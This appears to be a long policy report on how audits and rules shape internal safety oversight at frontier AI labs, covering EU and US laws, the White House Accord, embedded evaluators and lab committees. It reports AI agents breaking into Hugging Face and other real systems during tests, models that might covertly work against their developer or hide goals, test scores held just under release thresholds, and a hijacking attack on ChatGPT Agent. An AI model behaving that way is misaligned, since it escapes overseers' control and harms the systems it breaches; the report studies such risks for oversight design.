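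Bamberger and Mulligan thought the vagueness of American law helped. The FTC could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices but gave companies no checklist, so a company needed someone who could predict what the agency and the public would object to next. State laws also made companies tell customers when their data had been stolen, which made failures public and expensive. A privacy officer could use both threats to win an argument with the head of a product team.

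Edelman blamed a vague law for symbolic offices, while Bamberger and Mulligan credited one with powerful offices. The difference may be enforcement, which was weak in Edelman's account but visible in theirs. This would fit Short and Toffel's finding that companies needed active regulators before they would report on themselves. Germany shows that a law doesn't have to be vague to produce powerful offices. German law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and protected that person from dismissal, and these officers became influential.

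The evidence is mostly what privacy officers said about their own importance, and in the United States the researchers began with people whom others in the field considered leaders. Less successful officers might have described the job differently. Facebook also fits the theory poorly. It operated under the kind of law that Bamberger and Mulligan describe and appointed two chief privacy officers in November 2011, as it settled with the FTC, but Kogan still collected his data about three years later.

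### How to recognise symbolic oversight

The most convincing test is to repeat the unit's work. An outsider can redo a random sample of its checks, as in Gujarat, and compare the results. The outsider can also plant a harmless fault that only a few people know about and see whether the unit finds it. A lab could do this by altering a few entries in the logs that its reviewers are supposed to read.

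Results that are always slightly better than required are another warning sign. If every new model scores just under the level at which the lab's own policy would delay release, someone else should rerun the tests.

Another test is to take a failure that has become public and check what the unit had reported about it. PwC's 2017 assessment does badly on this test because it missed Cambridge Analytica, which Facebook had known about for more than a year. Even good monitors miss things, so one missed failure proves little, but several would be hard to excuse.

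An outsider can compare what managers planned before a review with what they did afterwards, and can ask product teams which ideas they dropped before submitting them, and why. An outsider can also check how the unit classifies complaints. If employees often allege that a safety rule has been broken and the unit nearly always records a disagreement between colleagues, it is probably doing what Edelman's complaint handlers did.

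Headcount is a weaker sign of real oversight, because although two people can hardly monitor a large company, 3,000 people may spend their time filling out forms. An office's survival is also weak evidence. The personnel offices of the 1980s kept spreading after enforcement fell, partly by taking on a different purpose.

Any of these signs will become less reliable once a lab knows that auditors are looking for it. If auditors count delayed launches, for instance, a lab can schedule a few launches too early and then delay them. Auditors would do better to vary what they examine and choose some of it at random.

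## What audit rules now require inside frontier AI labs

As of December 2026, no American or European official conducts regular, mandatory audits of a frontier AI lab. The European Union can examine a powerful model without the developer's consent, but it doesn't have to. British and American institutes test models by agreement with the labs. Most other rules and pledges rely on private auditors or only require labs to publish their safety plans.

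Several of the audit rules also require labs to set up their own checks, so internal oversight will probably grow in 2027 even if audits have no effect on how much oversight labs choose to build.

The table covers the main laws, bills and pledges. It includes the "embedded evaluators" at Anthropic and OpenAI, who are outsiders working inside a lab with some of an employee's access.

| Instrument | Who audits | Who chooses and pays | What they examine | Internal oversight required | Penalty | Start | In force? |
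|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The EU | Powerful models and their developers' compliance | No particular unit | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators, for many model tests | The developer | The model's risks | People responsible for managing risks, checking that work and overseeing it from the board | None of its own | August 2025 | Yes, for signatories |
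| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | Governance practices and an anonymous reporting channel | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Private verifiers with state accreditation | The developer | Whether the developer meets the verifier's standards | Up to the verifier | None; certification would limit liability | – | Reportedly failed |
| California AB 1405 | Private auditors on a state register | The auditor's client | Depends on the audit | None | Unclear | 2027, in the bill | Unclear |
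| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors, every year | Probably the developer | Safety practices | Unclear | Unclear | Audits from 2028 | Enacted, but no audits yet |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody, but a new state office supervises developers | – | – | Governance practices | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Not yet |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The developer | Whether the developer follows its safety framework, and whether the framework is good enough | Risk management and governance | Includes emergency restrictions | – | No, still a bill |
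| US and British institutes | Officials | The government | Dangerous abilities and security flaws | None | None | By 2024 | Yes, by agreement |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR and Accenture | Anthropic chooses them and pays Accenture | Models, safety practices and risk management | None | None | September 2026 | Yes, voluntary |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI chooses them | Selected models, tests and monitoring | None | None | November 2026 | Yes, voluntary |
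| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | The company | Whether the company's controls work | An internal team and an independent board committee | None | September 2026, with deadlines in December and January | Yes, voluntary |

### European powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to the source code.

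Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers. A company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million. But the Act sets no schedule for evaluations, so it is hard to tell how likely a lab is to face one.

The Act doesn't require any particular internal unit, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, nearly does. A signatory has to make somebody responsible for each of four jobs: managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, providing assurance that the risk management is adequate, and overseeing all of this at board level. This is essentially the three lines model. Signatories must also generally bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

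OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, so comparing its monitors with those of the signatories might show roughly what the code added, though a comparison with only one company would be weak evidence. The comparison became harder in September 2026, when Meta joined the White House Accord and promised to have an internal team too.

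### American state laws

California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and then follow it. The plan must describe the governance practices that will ensure staff carry it out. The law doesn't require an outside audit, although an earlier draft did.

The law does require an anonymous channel through which employees who work on these risks can report a danger. Officers and directors must generally see the reports at least once a quarter. This gives leaders one of the ways around middle managers that Downs thought they needed. But the law orders this oversight, and the penalty for neglecting the law is small. The maximum fine is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion of annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes.

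New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. The department has long examined banks, so the office might eventually do something like bank supervision, although the Act doesn't require regular audits.

Illinois went further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. Private auditors will conduct them, so the evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley is more relevant than the evidence about resident inspectors. The delay could help researchers, because a lab that hires internal monitors in 2027 may be preparing for its first audit. But the labs that signed the Accord have promised to form internal teams just before then, so the reason for any new hiring will be hard to identify.

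What California has done about auditors is less clear. SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. It failed, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. But soon afterwards Leicht, who writes about AI policy, counted California among the states that had adopted private verification. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), also mentions new Californian laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. This description fits AB 1405, a bill to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, but the firm gives no bill numbers. A register of auditors would not in itself require audits or internal oversight.

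Connecticut has a more definite scheme, a pilot in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers, according to AI Frontiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The pilot resembles the practice of giving companies credit for compliance programmes, which Krawiec criticised, and it has the same weakness if judges can't tell good certificates from bad ones.

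Courts may also order some oversight. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, calling the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found. The suit would also force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, and it seeks $2,500 for each violation (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If California wins or settles, OpenAI could come under an order much like the ones the FTC imposed on Facebook.

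### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the main sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. According to the pseudonymous commentator amuse in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, large developers would have to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of their models and decisions to deploy them. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developers followed their frameworks. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed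 private verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, even when only the company's own staff were using the model.

PwC's clean reports on Facebook show why it isn't enough to check that a company follows its own rules. A lab that has to satisfy a verifier could strengthen its risk team, but it might also just rewrite its framework.

The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, and the GAO would report every year on whether there were enough of them and whether they were independent. The bill's critics worry about the number of verifiers, and amuse argues that a shortage of qualified firms could keep new companies out of the market even if the legal standard were reasonable.

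OpenAI supports the bill's third-party audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company may sincerely think audits are useful and also prefer choosing a private auditor to being assigned an official. Leicht doubted that Congress would act in time because midterm elections were approaching and a divided government was likely afterwards.

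### What the government institutes test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute have done the most government testing of frontier models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test, in which CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's experts at first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

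This was a valuable discovery, but it was about a product, not how OpenAI's staff check one another's work. The agreements with the institutes don't require OpenAI to have an internal team, and the company itself described the benefits of the tests.

An executive order in June 2026 gave the American government a larger role. Under its voluntary arrangement, a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft had allowed 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order.

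A lab that expects officials to spend a month testing its AI has some reason to look for embarrassing flaws first. But the officials can't penalise it for missing one, and their testing framework is secret, so the arrangement resembles the low-penalty case in the single-fault model, where audit made the firm monitor less.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The document, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, sets out four layers of control:

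1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
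4. An independent committee of the board oversees the system and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The Accord thus calls for most of what Schuett and others wanted labs to have. The internal team is close to an internal audit function because it checks whether other people's controls work. But the team must also ensure "that any issues are remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If its members design the repairs, they will later be auditing their own work. A lab could avoid this by leaving repairs to engineers and having the team only check them.

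The Accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

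The companies choose their own auditors, and the commitments don't require them to publish the findings or share them with officials. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord sets up neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The audits are therefore voluntary and private, even though the president asked for them. If they lead labs to build more oversight, that will be evidence about the effects of private audits or White House pressure, and only weak evidence about government audit.

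The internal teams would also be poor evidence of induced oversight, because the Accord, though unenforceable in court, calls for them. Only something beyond the four layers, such as a much larger team than the Accord calls for, might count as induced.

The dates set on 3 December make it even harder to tell cause from effect. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the same date, 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce by then how they would implement controls to monitor alignment and stop models from unexpectedly entering other systems. But the minimum standards for these controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, according to CNA. An auditor hired in December may spend a month without an agreed minimum to audit against.

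The wording is weakest for the board. Companies "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, so a company that tries and fails has technically met the commitment. The deadline for the internal team is firmer but easy to meet. Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already have safety teams, and a lab might simply rename one. The first useful evidence will be whom the team reports to and whether it has access to the information it needs.

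Companies may take the Accord seriously even though it has no legal force. Leicht thinks labs often do what the administration asks because they don't want to find out what happens if they refuse. Breaking a promise can also create legal problems. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, alleges that the company's public statements about safety were deceptive. But if a company keeps its promise only because the president is paying attention, its commitment may weaken when he turns to something else.

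President Biden's 2023 voluntary commitments for AI companies had mixed results. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review that found, a year later, some progress on testing and cybersecurity but more work to do on public reporting and on channels for outsiders to report problems. It wasn't clear that the pledge had caused any of this progress. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said explicitly that they would.

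### Evaluators working at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. The idea resembles placing resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants. Anthropic itself compares the evaluators to bank examiners, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

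Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch models during training, speak to employees and check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says the money should come from governments or a common pool in the long run.

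On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they examine. Accenture seems not to meet this standard, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may still do good work, but it has more to lose by criticising Anthropic than an evaluator that has no other contract with the lab.

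METR's arrangement looks much better. Since October, six of its employees have had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make narrow redactions for things such as customer data and model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

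Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those on the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is on the top tier.

Because METR's team sees roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, its reports could help test whether internal oversight finds problems that outsiders miss. Somebody could compare what each group found before it read the other's conclusions. If METR keeps finding serious faults that Anthropic's team overlooked, Anthropic's team is probably weak. But if the two groups talk every day, agreement between them would show very little, as it did at Davis-Besse.

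### OpenAI's narrower arrangement

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the terms are much narrower, as the blogger Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Six people from Apollo Research spend four months checking whether models might covertly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which sounds more like consulting than audit.

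Transluce's work is the most relevant to internal oversight because it assesses the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The first engagement lasts only six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the two organisations intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, and little other outside work at a lab comes as close to examining whether internal oversight changes decisions.

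None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Zvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI also restricts conversations with its staff. It decides which employees Apollo may speak to freely, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No evaluator can read the company's internal messages. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluator's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

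OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to other employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The programme requires OpenAI staff to approve interviews, read drafts, request redactions and decide what to confirm. It could therefore easily lead OpenAI to create a counterpart unit, but one that serves mainly as a buffer of the kind Thompson described.

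OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the company counts them as the external audit due by the end of December, that deadline may add little to what it was already doing.

### The dispute over who should audit

Supporters of private auditors think governments can't keep up with AI. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, says a fixed rule will soon be out of date. It wants several verifiers to compete on their methods and the government to revoke the licence of any that does poor work. Fathom helped to develop the idea, so its support is to be expected, but a regulator that could revoke licences would have more power over private auditors than one that only read their reports.

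Leicht argues, more practically, that the American government lacks the necessary experts, while organisations such as METR already have them and know how labs work. A lab's safety team might talk openly to a METR researcher, but not with someone from the National Security Agency present. He also thinks stationing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and compares them to the Chinese Communist Party's representatives in firms. The experience of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors suggests that officials can be present without taking over, although it may be harder to inspect a lab without interfering in its research.

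Leicht accepts that evaluators could become too friendly with a lab. He thinks the danger is greatest now, when labs can decline an evaluation, and would shrink if the government made evaluation compulsory. But he also says the government would have to oversee the evaluators and would need its own experts to do so. Private audit would therefore only reduce the need for government expertise.

AI Frontiers, in the essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects that under the plan developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports this worry, but it also suggests that private auditors can do well if someone other than the company being audited assigns and pays them.

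The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital if they judged a lab too generously. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents might well ask about the lab's internal monitors and charge less if the monitors were good. But the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer can pay, and an insurer has little financial reason to care about losses beyond that point.

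Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for compulsory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone aren't enough. Government officials don't depend on the lab for business, and evidence from other industries suggests that internal monitors do better when someone outside can back them up with penalties.

But government auditors have their own interests. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the think tank FAI, worry about models trained to secretly serve a particular person or group. Federal agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president or his officials. The executive branch also has a lot of power over labs, because it controls chip export licences, can bring antitrust cases, and in 2025 signed defence contracts worth up to $200 million each with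 four labs. A company might even bias its models in officials' favour without being asked, hoping for faster approval or a better contract.

One proposal is to create a technical team that answers to Congress. The GAO is a reasonable precedent because it already answers to Congress and pushed agencies to make their internal auditors more independent. The new team would need deep access. In one experiment cited in the proposal, auditors found a hidden goal in a model only when they had its training data and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A team that could only ask the model questions failed to find it.

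The conflict of interest is most serious for tests of political loyalty. An official checking whether a lab's risk team can see incident reports has less reason to prefer one answer, although a department that depends on the lab's models may not want to find that they are unsafe. It might therefore make sense to split the audits, for example by having a body under Congress test for loyalty to the executive branch and another regulator examine the lab's controls.

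None of these auditors can test a model very well yet. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test, especially when several AI agents work together. Auditors may therefore have to rely more on a lab's own monitoring, which covers the models in daily use. They would then need to find out whether that monitoring works, which is much harder if the lab chooses which employees they can talk to.

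## What AI labs have built, and how much of it audit explains

Very few of the oversight committees, officers and teams that AI labs have created seem to exist because of government audit. Labs created most of them because a more powerful model was coming, the company was changing its structure, or something had gone wrong. Labs have also closed or weakened some of these bodies.

| Date | Lab | Change | Reason given or reported |
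|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Google | Closed an outside ethics council about a week after announcing it | Staff protests over its membership |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Described a trust that gradually gains power to choose directors | The company's public mission |
| October 2023 | OpenAI | Announced a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks | More capable models |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up its Responsible AI team | Moving staff closer to products |
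| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI | Its leaders had left |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Formed a Safety and Security Committee | Training of its next model |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Made the committee independent of management | The committee's own review |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Put a co-founder in charge of compliance with its safety policy | A revision of that policy |
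| February 2025 | xAI | Said it intended to appoint "risk owners" | A pledge at an international summit |
| April 2025 | Google | Described two internal safety councils | Its own AI principles |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Promised that the committee could halt a release | Agreement with two state attorneys general |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Weakened its promise to pause training | Competitors might not pause |
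| July 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly broke up the Preparedness team, which it denies | Streamlining before a share sale |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Expanded monitoring and isolated its training systems | The July intrusion and a powerful new model |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Added a prominent safety researcher to the board and its committee | The researcher cited the risk of losing control of AI |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Described safety reviews at each stage of development | The July intrusion |

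OpenAI accounts for more than half of these changes, partly because its troubles have been so public.

### Committees and officers before the 2026 intrusions

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as a weak check on the chief executive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* lists Sam Altman among the committee's four leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became chair. By September 2026 the committee had the final say on releasing new models, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026). Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents.

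State officials helped secure the committee's power. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop it. OpenAI promised them that the committee would stay with the non-profit that controls the company and could halt a release. This is ordered oversight, but the officials got it through their ability to challenge a deal OpenAI wanted, rather than through regular audits of the company.

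Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure it follows its safety policy. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the officer approved decisions about training and release and told the board if the company broke its own rules. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. As a co-founder, he can probably get any file he asks for, but he is far from independent of the research he has to check. The company did report some of its own lapses in 2024, including a set of tests it finished three days late.

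Anthropic's board is also subject to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. Caputo's *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024) explains that the trust gains power over time until it can determine the lab's direction. But neither structure stopped Anthropic from rolling back its best-known promise, which was to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the rollback came in February 2026. Anthropic argued that a careful developer who paused alone might leave the lead to less careful ones.

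Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, appeared to have internal audit teams, which the younger labs seemed to lack. Schuett found evidence of these teams in company filings in 2023, but the filings don't show that either team had ever examined an AI model. Google DeepMind also had a committee to oversee its human rights policy, which played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind's two safety councils advise on research and review projects, but senior staff lead them, so they are closer to a second line than to internal audit.

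xAI, now part of SpaceX, has the thinnest public record. In its draft risk framework, it said it intended to make named people responsible for particular risks. Doing so would be a start, but stating an intention doesn't reach even the lowest rung of the ladder.

### What changed after the intrusions

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. If the disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, a competitor's accident led to some useful self-examination, much as Three Mile Island did among electricity companies.

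OpenAI has described its reasons in slightly different ways. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, named two developments that had underscored the growing risks: the intrusion, and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company had paused some training after the intrusion to secure its systems.

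The second reason matters because OpenAI's own policy had committed it to pausing development if a model reached that level of ability. This earlier commitment therefore seems to have helped change a decision, which is the top rung of the ladder, without any auditor ordering it. The evidence is weaker because the intrusion happened in the same weeks and OpenAI began to rewrite the policy that August.

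*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before staff can use a research model, and another before the model goes to customers. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out. It also says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, and overseen by the board's committee, but that wording doesn't specify how often either happens.

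All of this came before any binding audit of OpenAI, so it can't yet count as oversight produced by audit, unless the company was preparing for audits it expected. The FRONTIER Act reached Congress in late July, and the EU gained the power to fine developers in August.

That explanation fits poorly with what reportedly happened to the Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI broke up the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. A company preparing for auditors would more likely have kept the team together. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the dispute is mainly about whether one group still sees all the risks at once.

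Accidents and the arrival of more dangerous models are therefore the best explanation for the changes of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said the July intrusion had started a broader shift in thinking across the labs. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the timing of the changes is consistent with that account.

### Whether outside evaluators changed anything inside

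OpenAI had plenty of outside evaluation before the intrusion. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped test its models, and that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that such tests protect against blind spots.

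Those tests have led to fixes, and some have improved research. Apollo Research, for example, worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. But no lab seems to have publicly cited an evaluator's finding as its reason for creating or strengthening a named oversight body.

There are two possible exceptions. First, OpenAI and METR recently tested how well OpenAI's monitors withstood deliberate attempts to defeat them, although OpenAI described the exercise only briefly and did not mention any resulting change. Second, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. If OpenAI gives the people who run those tests more staff or authority after the review, that would be decent evidence that a voluntary outside audit can strengthen internal oversight, though it would not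 be evidence about government audit.

The investigation of the July intrusion probably came too late to cause the first changes. The outside researchers published their findings on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its safeguards, but they may have shared some of them with the company earlier.

### What internal audit would add

OpenAI has people who assess risks and a board committee that can stop a release. The committee also needs an internal audit team to tell it how far to trust those assessments. In a survey of 51 experts that Schuett cites, 86 per cent agreed that labs should have such a team.

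Gomez and colleagues describe how internal audit could work at a lab. The head of internal audit would first list the lab's main risks and the controls meant to contain them, then propose a plan of audits for the coming months, which the board would approve.

Auditors could examine a lab at three levels. At the model level, they might check whether a test for dangerous abilities accurately measures what a model can do. At the system level, they might check whether the monitoring would catch a model that tried to reach the internet. At the governance level, they might ask who can overrule the safety staff and how often that happens.

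At OpenAI, for instance, an auditor could take the last ten models that moved from research to internal use and check whether each review came first. She could sample alerts from the monitoring system and measure how long people took to respond. She might also ask the safety staff which warnings never reached the board's committee.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that a lab could have its own head of internal audit and bring in outside specialists for particular jobs, rather than employ experts in everything. They suggest keeping the most sensitive information to a small group or a secure room. Schuett adds that the internal audit team could receive reports from whistleblowers.

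Schuett also admits that little empirical evidence exists for these benefits in labs, and that much depends on whether the auditors are willing to criticise. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* warns that internal auditors may be lenient to avoid seeming to slow their colleagues down. Apollo sells outside evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the worry is reasonable.

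Listing on a stock exchange might require a lab to set up internal audit before any safety law does. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but a lab could comply with a team that checked only the accounts.

### What outside auditors would need from it

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an outside audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more private information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and look at the organisation as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced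 labs.

An auditor at the second level would therefore need records of how the lab makes decisions, details of training, and interviews with staff. A good internal audit team could supply much of this, such as a list of every safety review in the past year and the evidence available at the time of each. The outside auditor could then repeat a sample of the team's checks. Without such records, she would spend much of her time working out who had decided what.

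An outside auditor should rely less on the company's internal audit team as the audit level rises, because a company that wanted to deceive her could also deceive its own auditors or recruit them to help. The internal team makes ordinary audits cheaper but can't provide the proof that the highest level requires. OpenAI's current limits on interviews and access to internal messages would make even the second level hard to reach across the company.

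### Protecting safety officers from dismissal

Formal independence means little if the chief executive can dismiss anyone who exercises it. Caputo found this weakness at OpenAI in 2024. Its leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, membership changed every year, and the rules did not protect members from removal. The board depended on groups that the chief executive controlled for the information it needed to check him.

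Caputo proposes modeling a lab's safety bodies on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed by the president only for good cause. The lab's board would have to approve appointments to these bodies, and members would have similar protection from removal. A separate fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work.

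The fund could matter as much as the protection. Suppose a safety officer owns $10 million of the company's shares, and stopping a release would cut their price by 5 per cent. Stopping it would cost her $500,000 even if nobody could dismiss her.

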